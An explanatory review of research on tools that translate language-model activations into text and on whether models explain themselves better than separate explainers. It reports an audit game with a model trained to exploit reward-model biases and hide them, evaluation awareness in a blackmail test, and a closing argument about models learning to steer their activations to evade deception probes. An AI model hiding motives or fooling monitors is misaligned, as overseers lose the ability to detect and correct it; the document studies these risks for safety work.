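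An oracle can read models it never trained on, which may be the more important result for an auditor. A developer could train one oracle early and use it on many later versions of the same model. The first two tasks also support the argument from honesty, since the models in those tasks were trained to keep their secrets.

Anthropic points out that a tool this flexible could make inferences that the target model did not. The target might represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics could make that inference itself, and the auditor would then mistake it for the target's belief.

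### A channel narrow enough to inspect

Predictive concept decoders make this kind of mistake easier to catch. In Huang and colleagues' design, the encoder picks 16 concepts out of each activation without knowing the question, and the decoder has only those concepts to work from.

The encoder therefore has to pass on whatever would be useful for many different questions. The decoder's only information about the target is a list that a person can read, so it can't rely on a faint pattern in the activation that nobody could check. The decoder may still infer that the user is Irish, but an auditor can check whether the list contains "Irish" or only hints of it.

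To teach the decoder to answer questions, Huang and colleagues used conversations in which the target had assumed something about the user, such as their marital status. They trained it on 78 kinds of assumption and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough earlier training on web text, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation, so the narrow channel hurt performance little, at least on this task.

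Harder tasks gave mixed results. In one set, Huang and colleagues tricked Llama-3.1-8B into giving instructions for 50 harmful acts. They then gave the decoder only the model's activations on the prompt and asked what the model was thinking about. When the prompt presented the instructions as a lesson in a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. When the prompt had three characters tell a story one word at a time, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

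They also asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoders reported the hint far more often. The concept decoder without its bottleneck did so most often, followed closely by LatentQA. With the bottleneck, the decoder had little success until it had trained on 72 million tokens of web text.

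The concept decoder sometimes scores best with its bottleneck removed, which is a little awkward for the method. But this version generally outperformed LatentQA, which has the same architecture and training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the bottleneck forces the decoder to learn finer distinctions.

The bottleneck is most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was representing, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, so the decoder's explanation is probably right.

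Another example is less convincing. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues cite as support a legal concept that was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its label also covers full stops and references to future events. And they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, which rather invites an answer about liability.

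### Explanations that can rebuild the activation

All these explainers answer questions, so an auditor has to know what to ask. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no question. Of its two models, the *verbalizer* describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the pair is trained to minimise

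loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

with every activation first scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with a text as input and a known activation as the target. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs words. A small change to its weights changes the probability of each word, but the reconstructor receives only the words chosen, and the error can't pass back through that choice as a gradient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. In their versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards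 those with lower reconstruction error, making them more likely.

Both models start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it has to reproduce. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, presumably because the two models were converging on a private code. Both models therefore get a warm start from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.

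This first stage raises the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point keeps the text readable. But the summaries are another model's guesses about what the target is thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that they introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style, at least, survives the later training.

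The loss doesn't require a description to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information they rely on seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The descriptions still contain many false details, and further training didn't reduce them.

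The method also requires a lot of compute. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. The trained system generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a long transcript.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began to reply, and even before the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Four other transcripts, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, showed the same pattern.

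The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method is useful, because the descriptions led to a specific guess that the researchers could check without relying on the descriptions. It is also hard to think of a question for an Activation Oracle that would have led to this guess, unless the auditor already suspected the answer.

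The audit also looked for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is a problem for safety testing because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript it never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

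To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model grade the descriptions. They flagged a transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. It flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

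Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures moved in the right direction. They added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and the measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried. It fell when they subtracted the vector. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

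This supports using the method to compare tests, but not to estimate how often a model thinks it is in a test. The choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary, and on the blackmail test the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. The SWE-bench figure needs particular care because some of the flagged descriptions mention the benchmark's format by name, and a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without suspecting that it is being tested.

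### Changing a rhyme

If a description captures something the model uses, then editing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus 4.6 had planned its rhyme. They rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two activations:

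Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets how strongly the edit changes the model's activation, h. With the edit applied only at the end of the first line, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses became incoherent. The paper suggests that the plan may matter more at another layer, or may be spread over several tokens. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

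Another possible objection is that the edit contained the word "mouse" and might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, though the edit contained no instruction to give one. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the authors couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

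### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test was an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read about 52 supposed biases of reward models in a made-up academic paper, then learned to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had read that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to identify the target's odd habits and discover that the target knew they exploited reward models. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter had revealed some of the habits in a similar model, but never the motive.

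According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with a sparse autoencoder, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools. With sparse autoencoders, the agents could see individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not what connected them. An auditor that fails this often can't rule out problems in a model, but one success may be enough to start an investigation.

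The autoencoder in this test began as a copy of the target, the model with the hidden motive. Its training text never mentioned the made-up paper, but its starting weights already contained what the target had learned from that paper. It could therefore have picked up "chocolate" from the activation and supplied the rest from its weights. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on activations from a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although its weights had presumably started with the same knowledge. The activation therefore seems to matter, but it is hard to say how much of the motive came from it.

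An auditor may not mind, since the information came from the target's weights either way. But an unrelated explainer would not have known about the made-up paper, and might have found only that the target favors chocolate.

### Separate training, shared weights

A "distinct" explainer is usually still built from the target model. Pan and colleagues always start the decoder as a copy of the target, and the conference version of their paper (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) even describes the work as using language models to understand themselves. Activation Oracles typically start as copies too, as did all of those built by Karvonen and colleagues. In a predictive concept decoder, the encoder starts with random weights, but the decoder is the target plus an adapter. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the target.

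In practice, the explainer and the target often end up being different models anyway. Karvonen and colleagues use oracles made from an original model to interpret fine-tuned versions of it. Anthropic usually starts its autoencoders from early snapshots of a Claude model. These autoencoders also appear to work on the earlier pretrained model and on models that branched off separately, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't studied this carefully.

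The argument about audits still holds, since it requires only that the deployed model's weights stay unchanged, but an explainer copied from the target is less independent of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of the information in its activations into words at all. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. A copy could easily have the same limitation. An explainer built from an unrelated model might not, but it would first have to learn what the target's activations mean, and it could lose some accuracy in translating them.

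## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

If an unrelated explainer is much less accurate than a model explaining itself, an auditor has to choose between independence and accuracy. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how large this difference is. They report evidence of privileged access on all three tasks they tried, but much of that evidence could also be explained by similar models having similar activations.

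### Three tasks with known answers

For each task, Li and colleagues find the right answers with an existing interpretability method. They then train the explainer to make those answers more probable, using the same kind of loss as LatentQA.

In the first task, the explainer receives a feature's vector in place of a word and describes the kind of text that activates the feature. The training vectors are sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database. The test uses 1,550 features held back from training, as well as whole activations from web text, a kind of vector that the explainer never receives in training.

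The second task applies *activation patching* to the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The target also gets a short list of countries to choose from. The researchers pick one token and a block of eight or nine layers in the Paris run, and overwrite the activations there with the average of those from the Rome run. The explainer receives the Paris text, the inserted vector and its location, and has to predict whether the target's answer will change, and to what.

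The third task, *input ablation*, uses multiple-choice questions with hints, like those in the work on introspective coupling. The explainer has to predict from the text alone what the target would answer without the hint. No activations pass between the models in this task.

In the feature task, five models learn to explain the target, Llama-3.1-8B: a copy of it, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B, from a different developer. In the other two tasks, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learn to explain themselves and each other. Whenever a model explains itself in these results, the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target, and the target stays frozen.

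### Features and whole activations

For the held-out features, a language model scored each description from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the existing label. Whole activations have no labels, so Li and colleagues used a simulation test similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons. A simulator is given only the description and predicts how closely the activation at each token of a text lines up with the described vector. The score is the correlation between predicted and real values, multiplied by 100.

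The table gives both scores, along with the dot-product similarity between each explainer's activations and the target's on the same text.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to target | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (identical at the start) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
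| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 100% | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy beats Qwen by about 6 points on features and by more than a factor of two on whole activations. It also beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is from the same family and almost nine times as large, so size doesn't make up for being a different model.

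The scores for features are rather noisy, so differences of a point or two mean little. A person reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27% were real mistakes by the explainer, while about 43% had scored zero because of bad labels in the database. The scores for whole activations don't depend on these labels at test time, and they show the largest differences.

The bottom rows are more surprising because, on whole activations, Qwen and the larger Llama do worse than a method that only looks up the most similar training feature and repeats its label. They also do worse than Llama-3.1-8B with no training, although that score counts the best of five attempts with the vector at different strengths. Both outside models learned to describe features reasonably well, but the skill didn't carry over to whole activations, which were a new kind of vector for them.

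The projection is probably the reason, because when it starts from random numbers, it learns only from features and may handle anything else badly. Pre-training the projection on ordinary web text nearly tripled the larger Llama's score on whole activations.

### Learning from few examples

Li and colleagues retrained the Llama copy and Qwen on smaller and smaller shares of the data to find out how many labels each explainer needs. With 0.8% of the features, or 1,024 per layer, the copy reached 71% of its final score on held-out features and 89% of its final score on whole activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's.

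In absolute terms, the copy scored about 54 on features and about 44 on whole activations, while Qwen scored about 25 and about 10. The copy's score on features came close to the lookup method's result with the full dataset. The paper bases its claim that self-explanation is roughly a hundred times more data-efficient than lookup on this comparison.

The untrained model already scored 43.3 on whole activations, though it had its five attempts, and a small amount of training added only about one point. Most of the training the copy can skip on whole activations is therefore training in how to take in the target's vectors. Qwen has to learn this from the same few labels that are supposed to teach it what a good description looks like.

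This saving supports the efficiency argument in Li's essay, but it doesn't require the model to have any special knowledge of itself. The paper has no data-efficiency results for Llama-3-8B or for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection, and either might have had much the same head start.

### Similar activations as a rival explanation

Llama-3-8B explains the target as well as the target's own copy does, even though its weights are different. This is evidence against a model having special knowledge of itself, because accuracy should then fall whenever another model does the explaining, however similar it is. The chat version also matches the copy on features, but is about three points behind on whole activations.

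Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, as the target. On held-out features, a copy of Gemma scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Gemma's chat version scored 57.1, so in that case being better at following instructions helped more than being identical to the target.

Comparing the two versions of the 70B model is a more direct test, because they differ only in the starting point of the projection. Pre-training the projection closed about five-sixths of the gap to the copy on features and a little over half of it on whole activations. In the simulation test on the held-out features, the 70B model with the pre-trained projection scored about the same as the copy, 45.2 against 45.1.

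Li and colleagues point out that an explainer's accuracy tends to rise with the similarity between its activations and those of the model it explains. They present this as an account of where privileged access comes from, which is fair under their definition, since a model needs only to explain itself better than others can. The feature results show that an explainer does better when the vectors it receives are in a format it already uses. They don't show that a model has information about itself that no other model could learn, though a reader could easily take "privileged access" to mean that.

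The evidence for this explanation also has gaps. Four of the five explainers are Llama models, so the effect of similar activations is hard to separate from that of other traits the family shares. Qwen had no pre-trained projection, and its 0.1% similarity seems to describe the raw vectors, before any projection was trained. Even with a pre-trained projection, the larger Llama was only 21.5% similar to the target, so its remaining deficit could come from a poor projection or from something no projection would fix.

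### One decoder for many models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests a different model as the explainer, with much more help translating the activations. A single decoder, usually Qwen3-4B, reads activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. Instead of a single matrix, a small attention network with about 241 million trained parameters turns each activation into 64 vectors of the kind the decoder normally receives for words.

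Training has two stages:

1. The decoder stays frozen while the network learns to convert activations into something the decoder can use. For each activation, the decoder has to reproduce the text up to the token that the activation came from. The corpus for this stage has about 469,000 short texts and needs no labels.
2. The network then trains together with a LoRA adapter on the decoder, using about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts.

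Each question asks for a precise fact (such as a person's profession), a general property (such as tone or topic), or the gist. The scores below measure how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations | Llama-3.1-8B as decoder | Qwen3-4B as decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.421 | 0.402 |
| General properties | 0.356 | 0.353 |
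| Gist | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| All questions | 0.379 | 0.369 |

Llama does better than the other model on precise facts, but the two are practically level on everything else. Over 1,500 questions, Llama gave the better answer 51.5% of the time on this measure, and the overall difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The two showed no consistent difference when the target was Gemma-3-4B. The decoder's size also matters, because a 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly higher than Llama did.

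The same evaluation includes versions of Activation Oracles and LatentQA that put Llama's activations straight into a copy of Llama. They scored 0.362 and 0.370, about the same as Qwen3-4B. These scores weigh against the objection that the experiment handicaps self-explanation by sending Llama's activations through the same large network even when Llama is the decoder, which may lose the advantage of a shared format.

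In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers froze a Qwen3-4B decoder that had learned to answer questions about Llama's activations, and trained only a new network to translate Qwen3-4B's own activations for it. This scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 when both parts were trained on Qwen3-4B's activations from the start. In the opposite direction, a decoder that had learned on Qwen3-4B's activations scored 0.346 on Llama's, down from 0.369. The skill of answering questions about activations mostly transfers, but the translation has to be learned again for each model.

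These results make similarity of activations a stronger explanation for the gaps in Li and colleagues' feature task, but they aren't conclusive because the two tests differ. The questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are always about the text the target read, which an unrelated model can understand as well as the target can. A sparse autoencoder feature, however, may be a category that only the target uses.

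Accuracy is also low for every decoder. Two language models checked a sample of 50 factual answers against the source text and found at least partial support for the details in only 24% to 30% of them. A better decoder might reveal a difference that these are too weak to show.

### An advantage that needs no activation

Similar activations don't explain the results on the other two tasks as easily. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Li and colleagues found that the Qwen copy's predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time on patching, compared with 54.1% for Llama. On input ablation, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen's accuracy was 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on input ablation, so the skill comes almost entirely from training.

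A control experiment on patching complicates this. A Qwen copy trained without the inserted activation, using only the text and the location, was still right 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama was with the activation. With Llama as the target, the Llama copy scored 48.6% with the activation and 45.2% without it, both higher than the 41.7% Qwen scored with it.

So more than half of the copy's lead on patching remains when it has no activation to read. The paper doesn't report how an unrelated explainer does without the activation, so we can't tell exactly how much each explainer gains from reading it. But a shared vector format can't explain the part of the lead that remains when the copy receives no vector.

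A more likely explanation is that a copy of Qwen gives the same answers as Qwen. To be exactly right, an explainer has to give the target's answer as well as say whether it changes. If patching makes no difference, the correct response includes Qwen's original answer, which the copy can find by answering the question itself. Llama has to learn when Qwen's answers would differ from its own. The same applies to hints, since the copy can answer the question as if the hint weren't there.

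This is closer to what people usually mean by self-knowledge, because it depends on information in the target's weights that other models lack. But the advantage is in predicting behaviour, which is a different skill from reading activations. Any copy of the target would also have this advantage, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the deployed model would do better than a copy kept by an auditor.

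The size of the advantage also varies. With Llama as the target, the Llama copy was exactly right about hints 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%, a lead of 7 points, compared with Qwen's lead of 25 points on its own behaviour. The two leads aren't directly comparable, because the targets received different hints. Qwen's hint stated the answer outright, while Llama's gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". Li and colleagues chose the wording for each model so that the hint would change some answers but not others.

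### Earlier work on self-prediction

The idea of testing a model against an outsider with the same training data goes back to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, without using activations. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to continue "Early in 1931, the". If the model would reply "Kingdom of Nejd", the right answer is "i". Other questions asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether it would favour gaining wealth.

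The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples.

In their main test, Binder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to predict its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama's predictions were better by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o did worse because it had too few training examples, and concluded that this wasn't the reason.

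One proposed mechanism is *self-simulation*, in which the model works out its reply internally and reports a property of that reply without writing it down. If that is right, a copy of Llama could do this just as well as the original. The finding would then be evidence for using explainers that share the target's weights, but little evidence on whether the deployed model should explain itself.

Binder and colleagues also took a model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour with further training. Its predictions followed the new behaviour, and later work on introspective coupling found much the same. A copy made before the change would presumably go on predicting the old behaviour, so a separate explainer could become outdated. An auditor can avoid this by making a new copy whenever the target changes, but would have to train the explainer again each time.

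The advantage had limits even in 2024. The models failed when they had to reason about a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't improve related skills such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Barez and colleagues cite a later result in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted other models'.

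### A test with no advantage

The strongest evidence against privileged access comes from *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), which has the same lead author as Activation Oracles. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts instead of planting hints. An AI investigator flags unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways, and measures how often the behaviour appears after each edit.

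In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the description. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. They discarded the cases in between. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on questions about itself and, separately, on questions about the other. Each model answered questions about the other as well as the other model did.

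Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and read only the conversation, also answered the questions. On held-out investigations, the self-trained Qwen models, including one with 397 billion parameters, scored within 0.03 of Opus on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doing well on these questions seems to depend on careful reading and a general sense of how language models go wrong. If Qwen has any private information about why it behaves as it does, this training did not bring it out.

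### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. In the main experiment by Binder and colleagues, the explainer has to work out the target's reply without seeing it. Replies are usually a word, a number or a letter, so a model can plausibly compute its own reply as part of answering. The hint task by Li and colleagues is similar, because the explainer has to name the letter that the target would choose.

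In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the explainer can read the whole conversation, including the target's response, so it only has to judge whether an edit to the prompt matters. A model could in principle simulate its own response to the edited prompt, but such responses are often long, and models had already failed to predict their own long outputs.

The results on hints are harder to reconcile. Karvonen and colleagues note that Binder's group found no privileged access with hints, while Li's group did. Li's figures offer a partial explanation. Part of the task in that study asks whether removing the hint changes the answer, which is close to what the other studies ask. On that part alone, Qwen led Llama by 87.0 to 70.5 in explaining Qwen's behaviour, but Llama led Qwen by only 74.2 to 71.3 in explaining Llama's. A lead that shrinks from about 16 points to 3 with a different target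 and a differently worded hint could easily disappear in a third setting, though this doesn't explain why Qwen's lead was so large.

The studies on explaining activations conflict less than their headline results suggest. A copy of the explained model has a large advantage over a different model when the different model must learn to translate the activations from a limited set of labelled features, but a small advantage when it first learns to do so from hundreds of thousands of ordinary texts. The null result from Karvonen and colleagues has little bearing on this comparison, because neither of their trained explainers received any activations.

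### What separation costs

No experiment so far has found that a fine-tuned copy explains a model less accurately than the model explains itself. Pepper and colleagues got nearly equal results from small oracles and from a frozen model with a trained map in front of it. No one has yet trained a deployed model to read its own activations and compared it with a separate copy trained on the same examples. The two would start from the same weights, so a large difference would be surprising unless the deployed model later changed and the copy didn't.

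An unrelated explainer is less accurate, and how much less depends mostly on how the target's activations are translated for it. With Li and colleagues' labels and a randomly initialized projection, replacing the copy with Qwen lowers the score by about 8% on features and 58% on whole activations. With the large network and extra training in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, replacing Llama with a Qwen half its size lowers the score by about 3%. The extra training uses ordinary text, so an auditor with access to the target's activations can produce as much data for it as their computing budget allows.

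Using a smaller model as the explainer can save computation. Explaining a 12-billion-parameter Gemma with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen took 14.3 GPU-hours for one pass through both training stages, compared with 33.6 for using Gemma as its own decoder. Qwen's results on held-out data were slightly worse.

An unrelated explainer is still worse at recovering exact details. This matters mainly to auditors who are looking for a name or a secret word rather than the general subject of an activation. For them, a fine-tuned copy of the explained model is the better choice on present evidence.

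## Whether learning to read activations teaches a model to control them

A fine-tuned copy seems to explain a model about as well as the model could explain itself, so a developer has little accuracy to gain by training the deployed model to do it. That training may also be risky, because a model that has learned to read activations might learn to change its own. An *activation monitor*, such as a probe for deception or an Activation Oracle, would then no longer reliably show what the model is doing.

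The argument has four steps:

1. A model learns to report what its activations contain.
2. It uses this skill to predict what a monitor would find in them.
3. It learns to change its activations so that the monitor finds something else.
4. If its goals differ from its developer's, it has a reason to do so.

Suppose the monitor is a probe that computes a score w · h, where h is the activation and w is a direction associated with deception. A model that can describe h as "about to mislead the user" can report its activation. To predict the score, it also has to know or guess that the monitor looks for deception. To evade the monitor, it has to lower w · h while still misleading the user, which means producing the same behavior with different activations. Being able to describe h doesn't tell the model how to do that.

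### Three versions of the worry

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, come closest to stating the whole argument. They distinguish "read" access to activations from "write" access. They say that models that can introspect might be more faithful reporters and easier to audit, but that the same access could let them change what a monitor reads. It might also let a model influence its own training, since training updates depend partly on activations.

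Li and colleagues name two risks in the impact statement of their paper on training models to explain themselves. People may rely too heavily on the explanations, or trust the model more than they should. A system that understands how it works may also become better at deception, for example by recognising whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use, and behaving differently in each case. Such deception doesn't require control over activations, so the risk would remain even if reading activations and controlling them turned out to be unrelated. Li and colleagues recommend checking explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

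*Therapist in the Weights*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a more powerful ability called hyper-introspection. A model with this ability would have tools to inspect its own weights and activations, trace a mistake to its cause, and propose or make changes to itself. The author compares this to discovering that he hated mushrooms because he had eaten one at age three and had his stomach pumped. After he learned this, he tried some and liked them. A model that could revise itself like this would understand itself better than its overseers understood it, and they might not notice if it became misaligned.

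The author calls his essay speculative and concedes that introspection doesn't necessarily lead to self-modification. He worries anyway because the same companies are developing both. That may be a good reason to worry about the companies, but it isn't evidence that a model that learns to introspect will also learn to modify itself.

One reply is that opaque systems are even harder to oversee, so some introspection may be necessary. The author answers that developers shouldn't build systems smarter than humans. For present systems, he would rather they worked on ways for people to provide oversight than on tools that speed up the AI race. This position is consistent but offers little help to a developer who has to monitor a model now. The reply overlooks the option of a separate explainer, which can make a model less opaque without teaching that model anything. The essay also objects that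 selecting models by what their self-reports reveal would favour deception. This objection could apply to a separate explainer only if someone uses its reports in training.

### Reporting an injected thought

Models have some ability to report on their activations before anyone trains them to. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) using *concept injection*. He recorded a Claude model's activations on a prompt containing text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector for the concept of capitals. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything.

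Given the vector for capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when the vector had the right strength and was injected about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

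The result has other possible explanations. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman point out in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* that the vectors typically had to be two to four times their natural size before a model detected anything, so the model may have responded to the abnormal size rather than to a thought. The vector also stayed in place while the model answered, so it could have pushed the model towards talking about shouting, with "yes, I notice something" serving only as a way to start. In pilot tests on an untrained model, Thompson and colleagues found that detection fell significantly when the model could answer only yes or no.

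### Predicting what a probe would read

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested something closer to the prediction of a monitor. They adapted *neurofeedback*, in which a person watches a signal computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. Their models, from the Llama and Qwen families, received up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each with a label computed from the model's own activations:

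label = 1 if w · h̄ > θ, otherwise 0

Here h̄ is the average activation over the sentence, w is a direction chosen by the researchers, and θ is the median value, so about half the sentences get each label. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence, which amounts to predicting the output of a simple probe.

Llama-3.1-8B got better at this with more examples. It did best when w was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It was less accurate with *principal components*, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for, and its accuracy fell as the components accounted for less. It generally did much worse than a classifier with full access to the activations.

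Anyone can tell the moral sentences in this test from the immoral ones by reading them. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that an outside observer could infer what the labels mean from the text alone. The model may therefore have predicted the probe's output without reading its own activations at all.

This weakens the result as evidence of introspection, but it doesn't make monitors any safer. If a model can guess from general knowledge that its developer is looking for deception, it needs no special training to predict what the monitor will flag. Learning to read activations would then add little to the model's ability to predict the monitor, and the important question is whether it helps the model change its activations.

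### Changing activations through feedback

In a second set of experiments, Ji-An and colleagues asked models to imitate one of the labels. In the *explicit* version, the model wrote a new sentence of its own. In the *implicit* version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could only change how it processed the words. They measured control as

d = (mean score when imitating label 1 − mean score when imitating label 0) / standard deviation

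where the score is the activation's value along w. Models had clear control when they wrote their own sentences, and much less when they didn't. Control was generally stronger in later layers and larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range in the explicit version.

Some directions were much easier to control than others. For each principal component, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on that component by the average effect on all components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They conclude that a model can control a space of 32 to 128 dimensions, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components and chose the cut-off of 1.

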